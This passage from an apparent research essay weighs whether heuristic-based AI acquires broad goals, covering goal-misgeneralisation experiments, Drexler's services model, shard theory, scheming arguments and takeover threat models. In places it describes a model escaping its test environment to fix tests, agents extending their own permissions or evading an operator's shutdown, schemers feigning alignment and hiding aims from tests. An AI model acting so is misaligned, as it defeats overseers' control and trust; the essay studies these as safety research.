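Demski proposed worrying about all of them, which repeats the danger claim and its condition that the systems be equally effective. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected that this category would include every competent system. Demski agreed to narrow it by excluding completely short-sighted systems, such as one that answers each question well but never steers the world in any direction.

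Demski also expects trouble from systems in the middle of the range. A realistic system would compress its strategies into rules that each cover many situations, rather than store a separate entry for every situation, and he thinks such rules would probably follow "perverse instrumental incentives". An instrumental aim, such as gathering resources, is a means to something else. Gathering resources helps with so many tasks that a rule for it could easily remain after compression, and the system would then gather them where it shouldn't, without any planning. Demski offers little support for this beyond observing that such aims are a common theme of effective strategies.

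Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that Barnett had suggested in 2019. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent in mazes that held keys and chests. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. The hoarding is harmless here, but it is the kind of habit Demski describes. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the network plans.

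### Competence without the intended target

Goal misgeneralisation means a system keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but applies them to the wrong target. Langosco and colleagues produced a close analogue of the red-seeking lander in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and carried on competently to the end of the level.

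They also made the end wall permeable, to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, which supports Barnett's doubts about tools that look for a single objective.

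Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur without learned search, and that their work does not demonstrate such search. The problem shrank greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. That is encouraging for developers who know which two features to separate, but the lander's makers might never have thought of the colour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success with a method that needs less foresight, which chooses training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

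*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows why misdirected competence can be worse than plain failure. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, whereas doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. It kept following even though its inputs included information about the penalties throughout.

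Shah and colleagues found a milder case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher generated the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

The closest parallel to the red pad in a language model comes from Jia and Wu (2026). In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, they trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Without any note, the same models averaged 72–78% correct, so they often followed the note despite having the knowledge to do better. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect. When two of the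 models were told to ignore the note, they still followed it on 97% and 100% of questions.

Skill and target separated less cleanly on mathematics problems. Models trained with a perfectly reliable note reached only 32–41% accuracy once it was removed, compared with 81–87% for models trained with an unreliable one. Jia and Wu tested small models on a narrow kind of task and did not look at how the networks represent the note. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues used a more artificial setting in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They built language models out of several conditional rules and found that further training changed which rule a model followed more than it changed the model's underlying ability.

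### Whether bad habits line up

Demski raised an argument against his own position. If a system has no explicit goal, one bad habit gives little reason to expect another that pushes toward the same outcome. The lander flies to red ground, but its rules give no reason to think it would also stop someone from repainting the crater. We might expect such systems to cause isolated accidents rather than make a sustained effort toward one outcome. One reader replied that a single value could dissolve into "a cloud of interlocking heuristics" with much the same effect. Demski did not think his own argument was strong enough to justify ignoring systems without explicit goals.

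The evidence on whether narrow training has broad effects is mixed. When Jia and Wu asked their note-following models eight open-ended questions, an AI judge found no misalignment in the answers it scored. But *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on insecure computer code made models misbehave on prompts unrelated to code, and training on outdated bird names made them act as if they were from the 19th century in other contexts too.

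In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had not encountered in training. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often, which would not happen if its choices were haphazard. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different target. Nobody had rewarded the agents for ranking objects, so consistent preferences can arise without being trained for. The agents may represent those preferences explicitly, as Demski's argument would suggest, or the consistency may come from simple rules that respond to shape and colour.

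## The view that broad competence need not bring broad goals

The maze agents that Brown and Young trained ranked unfamiliar objects consistently, but only in mazes. A system that writes software, translates contracts and designs drugs might likewise have steady preferences within each kind of work but none that carry over between them. Several researchers expect advanced AI to look like this. They grant that a large enough library of heuristics could do everything a general intelligence can, but deny that it would pursue goals of its own across situations. If they are right, such a library could do the same work as a general agent and still be far less dangerous.

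### Services that build services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes what such a library might look like, under the name comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, one with limited scope, resources and duration. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, puts out a translation and stops. Knowing a great deal of psychology, history and engineering might improve its translations, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

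Drexler includes services that develop other services, because a fixed set would fail whenever somebody wanted something new. Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and no existing service can read its images. A development service collects examples, trains a service to read the images, tests it, hands it over and stops, so its task is bounded too. Development services can also build better development services, which lets the whole collection keep improving without any one system rewriting itself. The collection is general because it can grow to meet any demand, although each service does one job.

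Drexler expects optimisation to keep the individual systems narrow, because making a machine excellent at one job tends to strip out whatever the job doesn't need. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalise a system for the computing it uses and for its side effects, planning beyond the task is penalised too, and further training removes it.

This part of the view has held up poorly. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but companies now train one large general model and use it for translation, route planning and thousands of other jobs. More than four years after Drexler's report, a critic complained that its account of AI as services had neglected such models. Because the same network does every job, a preference it learned in one could in principle show up in all the others. That would be much less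 likely with separately trained services.

Drexler now puts more weight on how people deploy the models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he compares AI systems to the staff of a large institution. Several models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and specialised systems carry out parts of the plan with fixed budgets and limited authority. He had already argued in 2019 that such a collection is not a single agent. A client who distrusts one service can ask its competitor, which would be pointless if the two were one agent. However, if both are copies of the same network, they may share blind spots or preferences, which makes the second opinion less useful than it seems. Drexler also conceded that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that one might emerge without anyone intending it, much as evolution produced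 powerful agents from simpler ancestors.

### Why tools turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed using AI only as a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and then drive. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, for reasons that also apply to Drexler's services.

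A person who approves each decision slows the system down. If the person and the algorithm in a share-trading system each take one second per decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. As the algorithm gets faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, reaching 99% when the algorithm takes a hundredth of a second.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. A system that makes these choices well can learn more from less data. If an agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, it need never do worse than a tool, since it can just answer the question in those cases.

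The market has largely moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a Second Thoughts article on the AI industry, says Anthropic's Claude Code defined "the era of coding agents". Jack Clark (2026) headlined *Import AI 441*, an issue of his newsletter, "My agents are working. Are yours?" In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies build agents because users want them. Plenty of software has stayed passive, since few people want a spreadsheet that acts on its own, but companies have built agents where doing so is profitable.

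Drexler expected agents to be among the services, so these products don't refute him. A coding agent given a bug report reads the files, edits them, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and then stops. Gwern's argument explains why the agent acts instead of only advising, but gives no reason to expect it to pursue the same goal in its next job. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such agents, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services, not as one inscrutable agent.

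The products expose a weakness in the idea of a bounded task. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It was apparently still working on its assigned task, so the case is poor evidence that it had an aim of its own. But limiting the task had not limited the means the model used to finish it. Some customers will also want tasks with no limits. One critic of the services model pointed out that a person who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that earns it in any way it can, with hardly any supervision.

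### Values that depend on the situation

In Drexler's account, developers and managers impose the limits from outside. Shard theory suggests that a system's own values might be limited in a similar way. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory to explain human values, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Pope and Turner hold that a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that certain situations trigger.

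Suppose a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles. The smile activates her brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell the joke. After many such occasions she has a friendship shard. It affects what she does when friends are around or come to mind, but has little effect when she is filling in a tax return.

A shard can do more than a rule like the gaze heuristic. It might lead her to plan a reunion months ahead, using everything she knows about trains and hotels. Her general ability to plan would then serve a value that is only sometimes active. Several shards can also be active at once. Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* suggests that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating with each other, which might explain why people act against their better judgement and why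 moral reflection changes their values. The selector in such a library would be this negotiation rather than a separate part.

Shard theory suggests that an AI model rewarded for working code and for friendly conversation will acquire a separate influence on its behavior, called a shard, tied to each, with no single aim behind both. This is partly an analogy, since Pope and Turner started from theories about the brain. A network trained on millions of varied tasks might also develop shards so broad that almost every situation triggers them, and such a shard would be hard to tell from a general goal.

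### Whether a goal is more than a summary

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Pope (2024) later challenged the idea that an AI has an underlying goal at all. They were answering an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had reasoned that a schemer could do well in training with almost any hidden goal, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific one. He inferred that there are more possible schemers than honest models, so we should expect training to find a schemer, other things being equal.

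Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers. Among the functions that get all 992 examples right, those that fail on most other questions vastly outnumber those that succeed. Yet trained networks do succeed on new questions. We can therefore infer little about which function training will find by counting the possibilities.

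A defender could answer that goals are a special case because the goal comes first and produces the behaviour, a view Belrose and Pope call *goal realism*. On this view, an AI is an all-purpose engine with a slot for any goal. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that particular contexts activate, and that a goal is a description people may add afterwards if it sums up the behaviour compactly. They also argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, because an engine ready for any goal has to carry knowledge that is useless for its present one and can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. Belrose later said that this part of the essay was a fallback, and that anyone who already rejects the counting argument can ignore it.

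Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the planner would pick something silly, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The classifier has only learned simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in past records, and blackmail is not the best match for those features.

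The example is persuasive for a classifier this crude, but less so for a planner that scores plans by predicting their consequences. The sillier plan could also do harm, since a patient who needs surgery may die without it.

Belrose and Pope are also closer to Soares than they may seem. Like them, he defines wanting by behaviour, so his view doesn't require a goal slot. A reductionist could also agree that a goal sums up a system well if all its heuristics steer towards one outcome. The two sides disagree about whether training produces such heuristics. Belrose and Pope expect a model to reproduce the patterns of goal pursuit in its training data, but they leave open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar conditions, where many of the feared catastrophes would take place.

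### A prediction with a date

In reply to Soares's 2023 essay, one critic predicted that AIs would manage long tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that blind raters preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. If that happened, the critic was 85% confident that an AI as tool-like as OpenAI's GPT-4 could do it, which implies about a 60% chance of both. The critic expected most of the apparent agency in real systems to come from the program that keeps prompting the model, not from the model itself.

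The critic admitted not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, so even excellent novels by the deadline could not have settled the disagreement. Another participant suggested calling a system tool-like only if it is not useful to describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. A calculator can be described as preferring correct answers, but only to the sums somebody enters, and it does nothing to influence which sums those are. By this standard, a model that writes a whole novel can still be tool-like if it writes towards the ending its user asked for and doesn't try to affect what the user asks for next.

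### Whether conflicts turn into a single goal

A collection of local influences might develop into consistent goals during training. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of takeover worries, sets out Evan Hubinger's view that a model first learns a mixture of proxies and heuristics, and that further training turns them into consistent goals after the model has learned about its own training. Part of the case is that "care about X" is simpler for a network to represent than "care about X in these situations but not in those". Belrose and Pope argue roughly the reverse about which takes more of a network's resources. The answer probably depends on how varied the training tasks are.

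A system might also reconcile its dispositions by reflecting on them. For example, an assistant might favour speed when it writes software and caution when it handles patients' records. These dispositions don't conflict until it has to write software for a hospital. It might then resolve the conflict while keeping the two values separate, by favouring caution wherever patients are involved and speed everywhere else. Or it might decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth and apply that standard to everything it does, which would turn the two values into something like a single goal.

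A commenter who favours the shard picture thinks agents will tend to remove the inconsistencies they notice and care about, but will not want to become maximisers of a single goal, because that would require changing themselves in ways that conflict with what they already value.

An argument from decision theory suggests that they would have a reason to do it anyway. Expected utility theory assigns a number u, the utility, to each possible outcome o, and rates an action a by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

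EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o).

According to one argument, advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because an agent that doesn't do so will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, and advanced AI will not be so easy to exploit. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) that this argument fails. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists three claims that Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how an agent that maximises expected utility will behave.

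The hospital assistant can illustrate how an agent might avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. Suppose it has a fast plan and a safe plan, and no set rate for trading speed against safety, so it would accept either. It prefers the fast plan to the same plan with a week's delay, but it can't rank the delayed plan against the safe one. Someone could persuade it to swap the fast plan for the safe plan, then the safe plan for the delayed one, leaving it with a worse plan than it started with. It can prevent this by never accepting an option that it ranks below one it has already given up. Yet no utility numbers fit its preferences, because the safe plan would need the same utility as both the fast plan and the delayed one. Those two would then have equal utility, but the assistant prefers the fast one.

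Knowing that a system maximises expected utility does little to help us predict its behaviour unless we also know what it assigns utility to. Drexler points out that an agent that never acts meets the conditions for maximising expected utility, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once also meets them, because it has no chance to be inconsistent.

Reflection therefore seems likely to reduce conflicts, but it need not produce a single goal. This is only partly reassuring, because a system with a handful of very broad values could still resist anyone who interfered with one of them. Bales suggests that working out what sort of goals an AI is likely to develop, if any, may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of how it decides.

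### What would tell the two views apart

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* separates two properties that people often combine when they talk about goals. A system is internally coherent if its parts work towards the same end in a given setting, and behaviourally flexible if it can get round obstacles to that end. A rat that has learned to press a lever three steps away will walk six steps if the experimenter moves the lever further back, so it has some of both. A cactus is coherent but inflexible. Its spines help it survive by keeping animals away, but it grows them even in a greenhouse. A system that skilfully pursued a series of unrelated aims would be flexible without being coherent over time.

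According to the essay, future AIs will probably be both coherent and flexible when they work on a given task, but they probably won't form outcome preferences that hold in every context and extend beyond the current training episode. Soares's conclusion about danger depends on something close to such preferences, because he expects capable systems to pursue ends that nobody trained them for or asked for.

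An experiment could look for these preferences by giving one model many unrelated jobs, such as fixing code, booking travel and summarising court cases. Each job would include an opportunity unrelated to the work, such as a way for the model to extend its own permissions. The model might take the opportunity in every job out of habit, just as it might be polite in every job, so the researchers would then block the easy route. The results would favour Soares if the model found other routes to the same outcome in job after job and did its work less well as a result. They would favour shard theory if the model took the opportunity only where the setting resembled its training, or gave up when blocked. Researchers could also repeat the test on successive models. If Soares is right, this persistence should grow as models get better at long tasks, while his critic would expect little or no growth.

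A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model that had a lasting aim and recognised the test would have a reason to hide it. Very long jobs also make the distinction less clear. An agent that runs a company for a year must handle recruitment, lawsuits, competitors and perhaps an attempt to replace it, all as part of one task. If it pursues profit flexibly throughout, its goal covers many situations, even though it came from a prompt and has an end date. Drexler would divide the year into bounded pieces and have people choose what to do next, but each choice takes time, and Gwern's argument implies that competitors will be tempted to skip these human decisions.

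## The view that heuristics fail in ways that limit harm

An agent that runs a company for a year without human decisions will meet situations that nobody trained it for. A planner with a good world model may cope with them, but a library of heuristics needs a rule that happens to fit. A library might therefore break down before it could do harm on the largest scale. If so, it matters less whether the library has broad goals, because it couldn't keep pursuing them once people resisted. This argument combines points from several writers, not all of whom accept the conclusion.

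This view starts from an argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that AI systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as the power they already have allows. They also won't try to keep that power when people try to stop them, so it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem in time. For example, the power-grid agent that mistakes a heatwave for a cyberattack can lock the engineers out of its network. But if it has no rule for engineers closing the breakers by hand at a substation, the engineers can restore the supply that way.

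### The argument in steps

Some libraries might contain rules that do favour gaining power, such as a habit of hoarding resources. To show that they are also fairly safe, we need a longer argument:

1. Seizing power or causing destruction on a very large scale takes many steps, and people will oppose them. Cases where a single malfunction did enormous damage would count against this.
2. Opposition creates unfamiliar conditions. Whether it does depends on how many of an opponent's possible moves a library can cover, and so on how large the library can get.
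3. Heuristics fail in unfamiliar conditions. Experiments that give AI systems setbacks and new goals test this directly, and studies of what is inside trained networks help to show whether it applies to those systems at all.
4. The attempt therefore stalls. This requires failures to end the attempt and not just delay it, which researchers can check by testing recovery and by measuring how much a system's errors vary between attempts.

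Attempts with more steps are more likely to fail because each step adds a chance of failure. If an attempt takes 100 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A system that recovers from nine failures in ten gets past each step with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, and its chance of finishing is about 61%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a library of heuristics can recover from failures.

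### Many steps under opposition

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the security research organisation RAND, says he and two colleagues tried to work out how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, it would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without international monitors stopping it. In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and a way to keep operating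 after society collapsed.

This is good evidence that causing extinction would take many steps. But the team deliberately excluded smaller catastrophes, including the collapse of society, so a nuclear war that killed a billion people would not have counted. A catastrophe of that size might take far fewer steps.

### Opponents who choose the situation

The board game Go provides clear evidence that an opponent can create conditions in which a very strong system fails badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs beat them. One attacker lures KataGo into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture. Human experts learned to do the same without computer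 help.

KataGo uses search as well as a network that evaluates positions, so it is not purely a library of heuristics. The ring attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Evidently a planner can be brittle too if the part that scores outcomes misjudges some of them. Some planners may therefore also fail in ways that limit harm, but brittleness then distinguishes heuristics from planning less clearly than this view implies.

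The attackers could also run KataGo's network on any position, and they trained against a copy that never changed. People resisting a dangerous AI might not have these advantages. Developers have that kind of access to their own models, but they may not have time to use it during an emergency.

An attempt to stop an agent can also resemble a fault it was trained to handle. For example, an operator might cancel the agent's password. If the agent's training included many expired passwords, it may have a rule for finding another way to log in, and that rule works just as well against the operator. The agent's brittleness would help the operator only if the operator did something that doesn't resemble an ordinary fault.

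### Brittle systems and systems that adjust

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes systems that adjust to new circumstances and keep promoting a goal from systems that are brittle, or "sphex-ish". Brittle systems seem to pursue a goal, but the appearance comes from heuristics that stop promoting it when the inputs change a little.

Carlsmith has doubts about this view. He says the distinction between heuristics and planning is far from clear, and describes a spectrum with humans probably somewhere in the middle. A person can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task, which takes flexible reasoning, but she may also grab a cookie as she passes the jar without having decided to. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons about every trade, but his rules would fail if he moved to cryptocurrency. Carlsmith adds in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking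 AI an Existential Risk?* that all complex thinking consists of many simpler if-then steps. Finding heuristics inside a system therefore doesn't settle whether the whole system is planning.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour general reasoning, but he also expects pressure to work quickly in a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics. Even somewhat superhuman AIs could therefore stay partly brittle. He doesn't find this reassuring, since humans are partly brittle and still seek power.

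Carlsmith's discussion of scheming nevertheless gives the argument some support. A schemer behaves well because it calculates that this will bring it power, and it has to be ready to stop when it sees an opportunity. If a model's good behaviour consists entirely of fixed habits, no calculation can switch them off. Carlsmith also compares two equally able workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse because his distress gets in the way. If an AI's values and skills are mixed together in the same way, a schemer may perform worse in training than a model that likes the task for its own sake, and training would then tend to select against the schemer.

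### Having skills and acquiring them

Adding more rules may not cure brittleness. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in their own knowledge or supplying more training data, without making the system any better at tasks that nobody prepared it for.

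Chollet's example is a program that uses a table of situations and good responses to them. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and gives its response. With enough entries, such a program could master any video game, because developers can generate unlimited training data for a game. But its fixed measure of similarity determines how widely it can apply a stored response, and adding entries does not improve that measure. On Chollet's definition, a collection of skills, however large, is not general intelligence.

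He thought the AI systems of his time had the same weakness. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet accepted that later methods might generalise better, and recent AI systems have made large gains on ARC, the set of puzzles he designed to test generalisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. It also notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, so a system could learn new skills very efficiently and still only do what people ask.

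The definition also doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. A library with enough skill at hacking could do great damage without learning anything new. But the distinction suggests that a fixed library is at a disadvantage against opponents who learn. People who fail to stop it can try something else, and it will respond with the same rules as before. It loses this disadvantage if it can add rules during the contest, or if somebody adds them for it.

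### Failures that don't add up

An attempt could also stall because the system keeps undermining it. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Behaviour is coherent if it fits a single consistent set of goals. If the theory is true of advanced AI, its failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the sustained pursuit of a wrong goal. An archer with a crooked sight always misses to the left, so her errors add up, while an archer with shaky hands misses in every direction, so her errors mostly cancel out.

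To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people, including one of those four, ranked every entry by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. When he averaged the rankings, he found that among living creatures, among institutions and among AI models, the entries ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as less coherent.

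This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein presents it as a pilot study. The rankings record opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. Readers who commented on the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suspected that the raters had partly ranked the entries by how simple they are to describe. An oak tree seems coherent, for example, but an oak kept in a box without water would not pull a lever to get some. If those readers are right, the raters gave high marks for coherence to systems that work only in familiar conditions, which are the ones the argument expects to fail.

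The list of institutions is also biased, because people tend to name well-known ones, and an institution that is neither clever nor consistent seldom becomes well known. The less clever institutions on the list will therefore tend to be more consistent, even if the two qualities are unrelated in institutions generally. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) has since replaced the ratings with measurements of AI models' errors.

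Even if coherence falls as intelligence rises, more intelligent systems could still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability still rises fivefold. One commenter thought that developers will select for effective capability, since an incoherent system will struggle in the marketplace as well as in a takeover. Jakub Kraus makes a similar point in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* about the US Congress, which the raters put among the least coherent institutions. He thinks that if Congress had the power to achieve almost anything, it would still pursue useful intermediate aims effectively.

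Sohl-Dickstein also expects incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, and therefore less likely to surprise people. He suggests watching for systems that become more coherent as they become more intelligent, which would be a warning sign. Kraus is sceptical, partly because a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

### Accidents and patches

Accidents can be catastrophic too. Another commenter pointed out that people destroy amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. People do this without setting out to kill amoebas, and the amoebas die even though they are more coherent than people. If one agent is far more powerful than another, a careless act is enough. This reply doesn't refute the argument about stalled attempts, but it greatly narrows what the argument covers, because opponents can't disrupt an attempt that is over in one step.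 The limit Carlsmith describes also depends on how much power people have already handed over. A heuristic that misfires in a translation service spoils a document, but one in a missile-warning system could help start a war.

Developers can also fill a gap in a library once somebody finds it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this on KataGo, whose developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The patched program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and it won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy. They also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender, still won 81% of games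 when the defender did a moderate amount of search.

Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, and people find its variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common, as Chollet would expect of a system that gets its skill from large amounts of data. Patching helped somewhat, since the final defender was harder to beat than the original program when both searched deeply. In Go, at least, fixing known weaknesses is a slow way to remove brittleness.

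It also matters which gaps developers fill. Customers complain when an agent gives up because of a missing file or an expired password, but few will complain that it lets people switch it off. Further training could therefore make a library much more useful without making it much harder to stop, provided that what it learns about ordinary faults doesn't carry over to deliberate opposition, as the rule for expired passwords would. This is less likely to last if Carlsmith is right about demand. People want AIs that can do many things and adapt to new obstacles, and he thinks explicit reasoning suits that better than brittle heuristics do. Developers who meet this demand will remove the brittleness that was supposed to limit the harm.

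## How large the library must be and what selects from it

A library of heuristics would not be brittle if it held a good response to every situation, because no situation would be unfamiliar. René Descartes doubted in 1637 that any machine could have that many responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes him calling reason "a universal instrument" and arguing that a machine, by contrast, needs a particular organ for each action and could not in practice have enough of them. His objection is about quantity, so we can check it with numbers.

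### A conversation from a table

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine taking the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. Programmers have already listed every conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It repeats this for each new message, choosing only from conversations that match everything typed so far.

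Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. He adds that the same method could control a whole robot. If the robot's senses register only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs.

Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He accepts this because his argument is about the concept of intelligence and only needs the machine to be logically possible. The size matters more here, because a machine must be physically possible to be dangerous.

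The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limits the judge to 500 characters per message, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common English words, which still leaves about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length across, a length far smaller than any particle, so even a table covering only one message would not fit. For 50 exchanges, the table needs (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which doesn't match his other figures but doesn't affect the argument.) The entries must also include timings, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

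Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and each word carries five bits, which gives 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁷, or about 100,000. A machine the size of the universe that stored one bit in every Planck-sized cube could pass a 36.6-second test, and a universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the machine couldn't reach most of that storage in time, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

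These results rule out using a complete table to achieve equivalent behaviour in open conversation, but they don't rule out smaller systems that do nearly as well. Block suggests combining a few stored conversations with a bag of tricks, and McDermott describes one such trick. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a pure table needs separate continuations for every possible name, while a program can store the name in a memory slot and use the same continuation for all of them.

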